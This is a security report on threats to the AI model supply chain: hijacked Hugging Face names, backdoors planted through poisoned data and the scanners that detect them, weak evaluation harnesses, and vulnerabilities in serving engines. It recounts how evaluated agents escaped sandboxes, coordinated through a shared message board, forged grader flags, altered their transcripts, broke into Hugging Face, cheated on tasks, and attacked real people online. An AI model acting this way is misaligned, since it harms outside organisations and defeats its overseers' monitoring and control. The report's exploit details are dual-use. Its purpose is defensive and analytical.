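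In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the name again. An attacker could then upload a malicious model under the old name, and any program that still used that name would download it, even though the name was correct.

The danger is harder to notice if the organisation first transfers its models to a new account, for example after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs keep working and their developers have no reason to update them. If the organisation then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model takes priority over the redirect, and users see no interruption.

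Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. For each service, they registered one abandoned name and uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection back to them. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the machines running them. On Vertex AI, they reached a container with limited permissions. On Azure, they obtained the endpoint's permissions, which could give an attacker initial access to a customer's cloud account. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names that could be registered again.

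Google now scans daily for models with missing authors and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano said that the underlying risk remained. A company can look for warning signs in its download logs. Requests for a deleted model return code 404 (not found), and requests for a transferred one return 307 (redirect). If requests for a name used to return either code but now return a model directly, somebody may have taken over the name.

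Version labels can cause the same trouble without any change of ownership. A program that requests a model by name alone gets the latest version, so whoever controls the repository can change what the program loads. Private registries have the same weakness if they use a movable label such as "production". Saraf and Balassiano recommend requesting a specific commit, which identifies one exact state of the repository. This also protects against a reused name, because the attacker's new repository would not contain that commit and the download would fail. Requests without a commit also turn up in default settings, example notebooks and comments that people copy, so developers have to search thoroughly for them.

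Caches are another place where a name can point to the wrong contents. A cache stores a copy under a label and returns it to anyone who asks for that label. In the TanStack attack, the attacker chose the contents stored under the label that the release workflow expected. Checking a file's hash before it enters the cache does not help if someone can replace the file afterwards. The software has to check the hash again when it retrieves the file, and it should record both the name and the hash of each file it loads. Two different hashes under one pinned version would then reveal the substitution.

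### Who may change a private registry

For important production systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend copying a model into storage that the company controls, after scanning and verifying it. This removes the dependence on outside account names, but it gives the company's own permissions much more weight, so no single account should hold all of them. A sensible division is:

| Action | Who should be able to do it | Record that would reveal misuse |
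|---|---|---|
| Add a version | the training or import system, without permission to overwrite old versions | a stored version with no matching training run or import request |
| Approve a version | a reviewer who did not produce it | an approval by the person who uploaded it, or for a hash with no test results |
| Promote it to production | the deployment system, for approved hashes only | a promotion with no earlier approval of that hash |
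| Roll back | staff on call, to a short list of approved versions | a rollback with no incident report, or to a withdrawn version |

Each entry in the audit log should include the account, the time and the hashes before and after the change. If an entry records only that someone updated "production", an investigator could not work out which model customers were using. The log should also go to a system that the registry's administrators cannot edit, so that someone who steals an administrator account cannot remove the evidence.

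Rollback needs particular care because a model's signature remains valid even after a company finds a fault in the model. Suppose a company withdraws version 6 after discovering a backdoor and replaces it with version 7. An attacker with permission to roll back could restore version 6 without altering any files, and it would pass the serving engine's signature check. The company therefore needs a current list of permitted hashes in addition to the signatures. It could sign this list too and give it an expiry date, so that an attacker could not simply restore an old list.

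Approval can also be a signed statement. SLSA describes a format in which a trusted verifier examines several kinds of evidence and signs one summary of the result. Later systems can check that summary without repeating all the work. The serving engine could then require both the publisher's signature and the company's approval. This check would still work if someone exploited a flaw in the registry software to bypass its permissions, as long as the approval key was kept elsewhere. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that automatically verifies model signatures on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing servers, but describes it as an early alpha version.

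In *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, a proposal for the signing project, ralphbean considers how to keep a model's signed records with it as it moves from training to Hugging Face and then into a company's systems. If the company converts the model to another format, for instance from pickle to safetensors, the original signature no longer matches the new file. The company then has to sign the converted model itself and record the original file's hash. Without that hash, an investigator could tell who converted the model but not which model they had converted.

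### Bills of materials for models

A bill of materials for a model lists its training datasets, any base model it was built on, and the software it depends on. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean distinguishes it from a signature, which protects the files, and from build provenance, which describes how they were made. All three can use the same signed format. The bill is most useful after a problem is found elsewhere. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company with complete bills can search for every model trained on it, including models fine-tuned from other affected models.

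Signing a bill of materials only proves who wrote it. A producer can leave out a dataset by mistake or on purpose, and the signature will still be valid. Existing formats also have gaps. Liu and Tsai examined several specifications, including CycloneDX's bill of materials for machine learning, and found that none required publishers to tie a quantized model to the calibration file used to make it.

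A company can easily detect some omissions from a model's bill of materials by comparing it with the training job's data-access log and the packages that the serving engine loads. Any item missing from the bill needs an explanation. This works for models that the company trains itself. For a model from a public hub, the training logs belong to someone else, so the company usually has to take the list of datasets on trust.

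## Testing models before release and protecting the tests

A model can come in a safe file format, with a valid signature, and still have a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a rule, learned in training, that makes the model do what the attacker chose if a certain trigger appears. File scanners cannot detect such a rule, and the release gate's usual tests will probably miss it because their questions are unlikely to contain the trigger.

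### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

An attacker who can add documents to the training data can plant a backdoor without access to the model. The poisoned documents pair a trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants, and the model learns the link as it would any other pattern. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

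The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models, including three runs of every combination. They measured the attack's success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted a rise of more than 50 as noticeable damage.

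The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other behaviours. A 6.9-billion-parameter model switched from English to German after the trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger followed them. This model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so it would have passed a standard safety test.

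The figure of 250 comes from tests of a simple behaviour in models much smaller than today's largest, so it may not apply everywhere, and a subtler backdoor might need more examples. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples. Even so, the result suggests that spot checks of training data are weak protection. If 250 of a million documents are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has only a 22% chance of seeing a poisoned one. A company will probably gain more from controlling who can add data and recording where each batch came from.

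### How Microsoft's scanner searches for a trigger

Removing a backdoor is difficult even when a company suspects one. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training on adversarial examples made them harder to detect. The paper's tool, built at Microsoft, is meant only to detect backdoors. It needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger.

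Testing every possible phrase would take far too long, so the scanner first gets the model to reveal some of its training data:

1. It prompts the model with only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. Models often respond by repeating memorised training text, and backdoored models repeat poisoned examples especially often. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings.
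2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in these outputs and keeps the largest group of related strings.
3. It cuts the strings into short phrases, places each phrase before a few ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious phrases.
4. It tries these ten on further questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The third step relies on three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed when a trigger was present. The model processed the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output became more predictable, and its usual answer became unlikely. For a candidate phrase *x*, the scanner calculates

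*L*(*x*) = average over the questions of (*γA* + *δH* + *ζD*).

*A* is the attention from the question to the phrase, or how heavily the model weighs the phrase when processing the question. *H* is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the output, with penalties to exclude phrases that only end the answer or make the model repeat itself. *D* is the log-probability of the answer the model gives without the phrase. The constants *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* weight the three terms. A real trigger should lower *A*, *H* and *D*, so the scanner keeps the phrases with the lowest totals.

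Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. It detected 36 of the 41 models that produced a fixed sentence after the trigger (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It often worked without recovering the exact trigger, because part of a trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time.

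The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13. A hub with thousands of models would need to test the scanner on many more clean models before acting on its alarms automatically.

The scanner missed five fixed-sentence models, either because the second step failed to pick out the trigger from the leaked text or because the third step ranked the trigger below the top ten. BAIT, an earlier scanner that searches for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger, had lower detection rates on the same families of models and did not finish within 24 hours on one of them.

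The Microsoft scanner's final step limits it more than its detection rates suggest, because it checks for only two kinds of backdoor behavior. To find backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, it checks whether a candidate trigger phrase makes the answers to unrelated questions alike. To find backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks whether the phrase at least doubles the rate of security flaws. Both checks might miss a backdoor that made a model recommend one supplier or approve certain loans, even if the trigger were among the ten candidates. A company would have to write a check for each kind of harm it cares about.

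### Backdoors that trigger scanners miss

Some triggers can be worded in many ways, so there is no single string to recover. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user wrote about Harry Potter with obsessive enthusiasm. When they tested whether the model would leak its poisoned examples, only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. They did not run Microsoft's full scanner, but its later steps would have had almost no leaked text to use.

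Haselhorst and colleagues instead fine-tune a trusted model to match the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts do not contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ. The highest-ranked prompts should be close in meaning to the trigger.

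The researchers tested the method on eight backdoored models with 518 groups of prompts, and scored the top ten groups in each ranking on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 across the models, compared with 0.02 or less for a random order. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, assuming that any large collection would contain some. The method also requires a fine-tuning run for every suspect model and a person to interpret the ranking, so it suits a detailed audit better than a routine scan.

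Other backdoors avoid text triggers or keep part of the backdoor in hardware. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and BAIT did not detect it. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) describes a backdoor that works only on compromised hardware, and Microsoft's scanner never recovered its trigger.

A clean result from Microsoft's scanner is good evidence only against backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase that the model learned from memorised examples. These may well be the easiest backdoors to plant through public data, so the scan is worth running on any open-weight model before adoption. Companies should repeat it after fine-tuning, since the new data could add a backdoor.

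### The parts of an evaluation harness

The release gate's other tests run in an evaluation harness, the software that gives a model test tasks and scores its answers. The harness's results determine which models enter production, so it needs as much protection as the model repository. An attacker can tamper with the harness to get a bad model approved. A capable model under test may also interfere with it to get a better score.

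| Part | If it leaks | If someone changes it | Useful protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | a model may train on them and score too high | an easy task can replace a hard one | keep tasks private and record a hash of each version |
| Answer keys | the model can look up the answers | wrong answers can pass | store them where the sandbox has no access |
| Grader | the model can tailor its output to the scoring rules | every model can pass | run it on a separate machine and regularly submit work that should fail |
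| Sandbox | the model may learn about the host and other runs | the model can alter its tools and local logs | use a new virtual machine for each run |
| Package mirror | one run can see another's activity | later runs can load a substituted package | give each run its own read-only copy |
| Credentials | the model can act as the harness | a run can gain wider access | issue narrow, short-lived credentials for each run |
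| Result store | the model can learn which tricks worked | a failed model can appear to have passed | allow additions only, and tie each result to the model's hash |

The best-documented failure of a harness is the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, a model must attack a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. A harness operator could remove much of the motive for cheating by dropping tasks that nobody has shown to be solvable.

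The flags that served as answer keys were also weak. METR's review of the agents' records, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that within hours the agents had worked out how the harness generated its flags and could produce one for any task. They considered these flags unusable because they expected the grader to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the flags would have passed. If the agents had known this, they could have cheated quietly, and OpenAI might have seen only unusually good scores.

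The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted. Many runs used the same Artifactory credential, and the store did not keep their activity separate. Agents used the store to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet through previously unknown vulnerabilities. One run replaced the contents of a trusted software image in Artifactory's cache. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run loaded the replacement.

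The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%), METR found that an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. These cases were small tests of the technique, but METR can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true only if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received. A harness needs to record commands and network traffic from outside the sandbox, where the model cannot edit the record.

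### How often models cheat

Cheating of this kind is common enough that companies now measure it. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 and has tested 20 models. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

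Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one example, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

The table combines Gray Swan's figure for Gemini 4 Neon with figures from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), published by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

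| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models, but not the gap between any of these three and Grok 4.7. The two Google models also differ greatly, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how a model will behave.

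Some OpenAI and Anthropic models cheated at higher rates in hacking tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates over 475 runs per model, including 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. These models are older than the leaders in Gray Swan's table, and the tasks differ, so the figures do not show whether cheating has become less common. Models searched for solutions online, attacked systems outside the task and probed the evaluation software for answers, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

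Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. The institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. A release gate should therefore use records of what the model did to check for cheating, and staff should review some of the runs that passed, because successful cheating is recorded as a pass.

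Even a low rate of cheating matters in a large test. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in July. If agents cheated in 0.8% of runs, there would be about 160 cases in 20,000 runs. The rate would probably be higher in a test where many tasks are impossible.

### Three weeks of warnings

OpenAI's monitoring raised its first alert about the ExploitGym agents 22 days before the company began to shut the test down. The main events, with times in UTC, were:

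| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reports a port sweep, a search for services that accept connections | Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert follows an outage of Artifactory | Responders find that agents have gained administrator access, and take Artifactory offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | Staff have removed the shared credential and blocked the known flaws |
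| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI's report mentions no alert |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI does not detect this |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | On July 17, OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool reports unusual identity-related activity at 12:03 | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
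| July 20 | OpenAI finds stolen Hugging Face credentials | It informs Hugging Face and blocks new ExploitGym runs |

The monitoring tool worked on June 27, and responders found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. Staff then made the mistake of letting the run continue. The agents' port sweep was outside the systems they were supposed to attack, though perhaps it looked normal in a hacking test.

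OpenAI says that on July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although responders had identified it on June 27. Another internal team had seen an agent using such a board, as well as forbidden internet access, around May 26. Nobody seems to have combined these reports before the tests resumed. If the staff investigating on July 5 had first searched for earlier alerts about Artifactory, they would have known that agents had already misused it in more than one run.

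Before July 7, OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found. But the impossible tasks remained, the same kind of model was still taking the test, and agents could still use Artifactory. The agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight on July 8. Closing the exact route an agent used to escape a sandbox is not enough to justify restarting the test.

The July 19 alert came from activity against OpenAI's own systems, separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. Responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, and during that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A company should keep such credentials out of reach of the systems the tool monitors, or an intruder may be able to interfere with the evidence.

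Stopping every copy of the main model took even longer. On July 23, staff reported that all workloads using its family of models had shut down, and on July 25 OpenAI stopped training the main model. On July 29, staff found another version still running with little traffic. An emergency stop requires a complete inventory of running models, including experimental versions that few people use.

### The scale of the incident and METR's findings

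METR estimates that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files through the main message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Agents had also broken into four accounts on four services.

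About 95% of the agents were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, but these ran with reduced safeguards. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They joined because they expected the results to help other agents, and some took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks.

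OpenAI's account of the attack emphasises the agents' search for solutions to the test, while METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, since many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. If METR is right, better protection of the answer keys would not have prevented the attack, because the agents were looking for a way around a transcript check that, as far as METR knows, did not exist.

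METR's account is the best independent evidence, but it is limited. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigation covered the agents' behaviour up to July 13. It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or response, so the account of the alerts and the decisions that followed relies on OpenAI's report.

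### Isolation, alerts and the power to stop a test

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that the instructions and software of its coding product, Codex, could reduce attacks on outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the rate in the research setup. This supports using such protections in production, but models still need to be tested without them, since an attacker may find a way to disable them. Tests without safeguards therefore need stronger isolation than the finished product does.

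OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with network restrictions around each machine and the whole cluster. It has removed Artifactory from the research container service where the tests ran. High-risk runs may not reach the internet even indirectly, although some can use a service that stores copies of web pages. OpenAI is also adding sensors on host machines, tripwires for intruders, and regular attacks by its own models to test the defences.

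OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The monitors check for signs of cheating, data theft and attempts to bypass security. They are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

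That estimate is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI made it with full knowledge of the incident and does not say in its report how many false alarms the monitor would have raised on other runs. The method also depends on models continuing to write down what they intend to do. Since staff had already received a useful alert on June 27, an earlier one would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

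The new rules on stopping a test may therefore matter more. Staff who are paged can end the test themselves. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule would have stopped the June 27 run, because responders had confirmed that the port sweep was real. OpenAI is also building tools to end a test automatically when nobody answers and to halt every run of a particular test or type of agent.

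A rule that favours stopping will interrupt some harmless tests. For a release gate, an interruption usually means a delay of hours or days, which is minor compared with an intrusion into another company's systems. Frequent false alarms could still lead staff to dismiss alerts too quickly. The company should record every decision to continue after an alert, with the reason and the name of the person who made it, so that the next investigator can find it.

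### Live internet access in evaluations

In July 2026, the same summer as the OpenAI incident, models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) also describes unauthorised actions online.

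The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. It had given the model internet access and turned off the model's safeguards against hacking. When the institute repeated the scenario and said in the prompt that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, so a technical barrier was still needed.

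In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported similar problems. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

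Suspending internet access protects outsiders better than monitoring does, because an alert may arrive after a model has already sent a message or changed a website. But some abilities, such as finding current information or dealing with unfamiliar sites, are hard to test offline. Evaluators can use saved copies of websites and simulated accounts instead, though a model may behave differently if it notices they are not real. Evaluators should save all the pages before the test begins, because a service that fetches new pages on request gives the model a possible route to the internet, as Artifactory did.

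## Attacks on the software that serves models

After a model passes the release gate, a serving engine loads it and answers requests, often from strangers. Serving engines have the usual bugs of network software. They also process many users' requests together to keep expensive processors busy, and this sharing creates further weaknesses. An attacker can exploit most of these flaws just by sending requests, without touching the model's files.

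### The path of a request

A request typically goes through these steps:

1. A gateway receives it and chooses the model or provider that should answer.
2. The server checks the caller's key.
3. If the request contains a link to an image or video, the server downloads the file and decodes it.
4. The server applies the chat template and runs the tokenizer.
5. The scheduler decides when to process the request and groups it with others in a batch.
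6. The engine checks the prefix cache for stored results covering the start of the prompt, so that it can skip that part.
7. Workers, the processes that control the GPUs, run the model on the rest. If the model is spread over several machines, the workers send each other messages.
8. The server streams the answer back over an encrypted connection, a few tokens at a time.

### Gateways, keys and ownership

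A gateway holds a company's credentials for its model providers, so attackers gain a lot by compromising one. In March 2026, attackers published two versions of the LiteLLM gateway that stole credentials.

The key check is often missing because the software comes with it turned off. vLLM accepts requests from anyone unless the operator sets a key, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) reports that 32,723 Ollama servers and 1,221 llama.cpp servers were reachable from the internet on July 4, 2026. People mainly use both programs to run models on their own computers, so many owners probably never meant to offer a public service. The count does not show how many of these servers required a key.

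A key identifies the caller, but the server must also check which data that caller may open. Ibrahim and colleagues found this check missing from llama.cpp's option to save and restore a conversation's state. They had one client save a conversation containing a secret, then had a second client request it using its own valid key. The server restored the conversation in all 200 trials. When asked to continue it, the model repeated the secret in 126 trials. Two of the four models repeated it every time and one only once in 50 trials, but even when a model did not repeat the secret, the server had already given the second client access to the first client's data. The server could prevent this by recording which key created each saved conversation and refusing requests made with any other key.

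### Images and videos from strangers

When a user sends a link to an image, the server that downloads it is usually inside the company's network. An attacker can therefore submit an internal address and have the server contact machines that outsiders cannot reach. This flaw is called server-side request forgery.

LMDeploy, a model-serving engine from Shanghai AI Laboratory, had a flaw in its image loader (CVE-2026-33626, severity 7.5 out of 10). According to the maintainers' advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), the loader "fetches arbitrary URLs without validating internal/private IP addresses". Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack on a vulnerable server that the security company had put online as a decoy. The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, looking for databases and trying to get credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service, which issues them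 to programs on the machine. They also tried a control address that requires no key and can disconnect parts of a cluster.

The attack began 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page. The project had published the advisory in its own repository on April 18, about three and a half days before the attack, but Sysdig counts from the later publication because repository notices are hard to search. The target was a decoy, so the attack is not evidence that any company lost data. Sysdig found no public exploit code. It thinks the advisory was detailed enough for a language model to write an exploit, but it has no direct evidence that this attacker used a language model.

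LMDeploy 0.12.3 blocks the internal addresses that the attacker tried. Sysdig also recommends enforcing the newer version of Amazon's metadata service, which requires a token that a simple image download cannot obtain. Its other main recommendation is to let serving machines connect only to model storage and logging systems. This would limit the damage from similar flaws in any engine, but would stop the server from downloading users' images. A company that needs image links can download the files on a separate machine that has no credentials and no access to internal systems.

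Decoding the file is dangerous too. CVE-2026-22778 in vLLM allowed remote code execution by combining an error message that revealed a memory address with a buffer overflow in a third-party video decoder, which wrote past the end of the memory reserved for it. According to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the leaked address reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about eight. Keeping internal details out of error messages would have made the overflow much harder to exploit.

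The flaw affected versions from 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, which fixed it, but only on servers running a video model. Setting an API key did not protect these servers, because one route processed the video before checking the key. OSV gives the flaw a severity of 9.8, yet MITRE's record listed no known exploitation the day after publication. LMDeploy's flaw had a lower score but was attacked within hours of reaching GitHub's main page, so a company should not use severity scores alone to decide which update to install first.

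### Input that bypasses the tokenizer

Text can also be dangerous before it reaches the model, as with the chat-template flaws in SGLang and other engines. An option in vLLM lets users skip the tokenizer and send embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. After an earlier vulnerability, vLLM's developers added a check for malformed embeddings, but it relied on a setting shared by the whole process.

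OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* describes how an attacker could bypass the server's check for malformed embeddings by putting several sets of embeddings in one request. The server processed the sets at the same time, so processing one could turn off the check while another was going through it. A test that sent one malformed set at a time would not have revealed the flaw. Version 0.26.0 fixed it.

### ShadowMQ and messages between workers

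Workers often exchange messages through ZeroMQ, a library for passing data between programs. One of its functions deserializes incoming messages with pickle, which can run code in a message just as it can in a model file. Oligo Security found several engines using this function on network connections that required no authentication. Anyone who could reach such a connection could run commands on the machine.

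Oligo found the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then in other projects, and named the pattern ShadowMQ. It had spread partly because developers copied code. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's server borrowed from both. The projects fixed it in different ways:

| Software | Flaw | Date | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | replaced pickle with JSON, a text format for data |
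| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | replaced the old engine with a safe default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | added a check that the sender knows a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format |

Replacing pickle is the strongest of these fixes because the new formats carry only data. If the receiver still uses pickle and relies on a secret key to block unauthorized senders, anyone who steals the key can run code on it.

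When Oligo published its findings, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable. Oligo says known flaws like these persist without CVE numbers, so a company that searched only vulnerability databases could have missed them. Companies should also search an engine's code for pickle, especially if the developers adapted that code from another project.

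Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. Many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so this is not a count of vulnerable engines. Still, workers rarely need to accept outside connections, and putting them on a private network protects them even from unreported flaws.

### How GRIEF tests an engine under load

Some failures occur only when certain requests overlap. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, built a tool called GRIEF to find them. GRIEF is a fuzzer, a program that tests software by sending it many altered inputs. Most fuzzers alter one file or message at a time, but GRIEF alters a whole schedule of requests:

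1. It starts with a timed list of requests, cancellations and disconnections.
2. It shifts their timing, adds or removes events, or joins parts of two lists.
3. It runs the result on a live engine and looks for delays, crashes, corrupted answers and cache memory that the engine fails to release.
4. It replays anything suspicious under controlled conditions to see whether the problem recurs.

A changed answer doesn't prove there is a bug, because tiny rounding differences can make a model choose another token. GRIEF therefore finds the first token that differs and calculates

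Δ = *L*(*y*′) − *L*(*y*),

where *y* is the original token, *y*′ is the token from the replay, and *L* is each token's log-probability in the replay. If *y* is among the most likely tokens and Δ is below a small tolerance, GRIEF treats the difference as harmless. A large Δ means that rounding is an unlikely explanation.

Zhao and colleagues ran eight-hour tests of vLLM and SGLang with a small Qwen model. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, and developers confirmed ten. Their breakdown covers 13 of the 15: seven corrupt data or break the isolation between requests, four cause severe delays, and two crash or hang the engine.

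In one vLLM test, eight clients sent ordinary requests, and their median wait for a first token was 12.1 milliseconds. An attacker then repeatedly sent one kind of valid request, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, with a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The operating system kept pausing the engine's main loop, so the GPU was idle between batches. A limit on simultaneous requests would not have stopped this attack. Fairer scheduling inside the engine would not have stopped it either, because the scheduler also depends on that loop.

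GRIEF crashed the SGLang serving engine after about two minutes of testing. The crash required a particular mix of requests for a base model and two LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customize the base model. Each request was valid on its own, but together they left the scheduler with an incorrect list of active adapters. The engine kept answering other requests before it crashed, so the last entries in its logs looked normal.

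Ordinary tests miss such bugs because they usually check one request or one answer at a time. Health checks may not help either, since the stalled vLLM server was still running and reported no errors. Operators need to monitor how long each customer waits for the first token. If waits rise sharply while GPU use falls, the engine may be stuck.

### Data that crosses between users

The corruption bugs are harder to judge. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, a model running alone correctly answered 87 to an arithmetic problem in all ten trials. When they sent a trigger request at the same time, it answered 63 in all ten. An ordinary request sent at the same time did not have this effect. They attributed the error to leftover data in the cache, and the flaw was assigned CVE-2026-7141.

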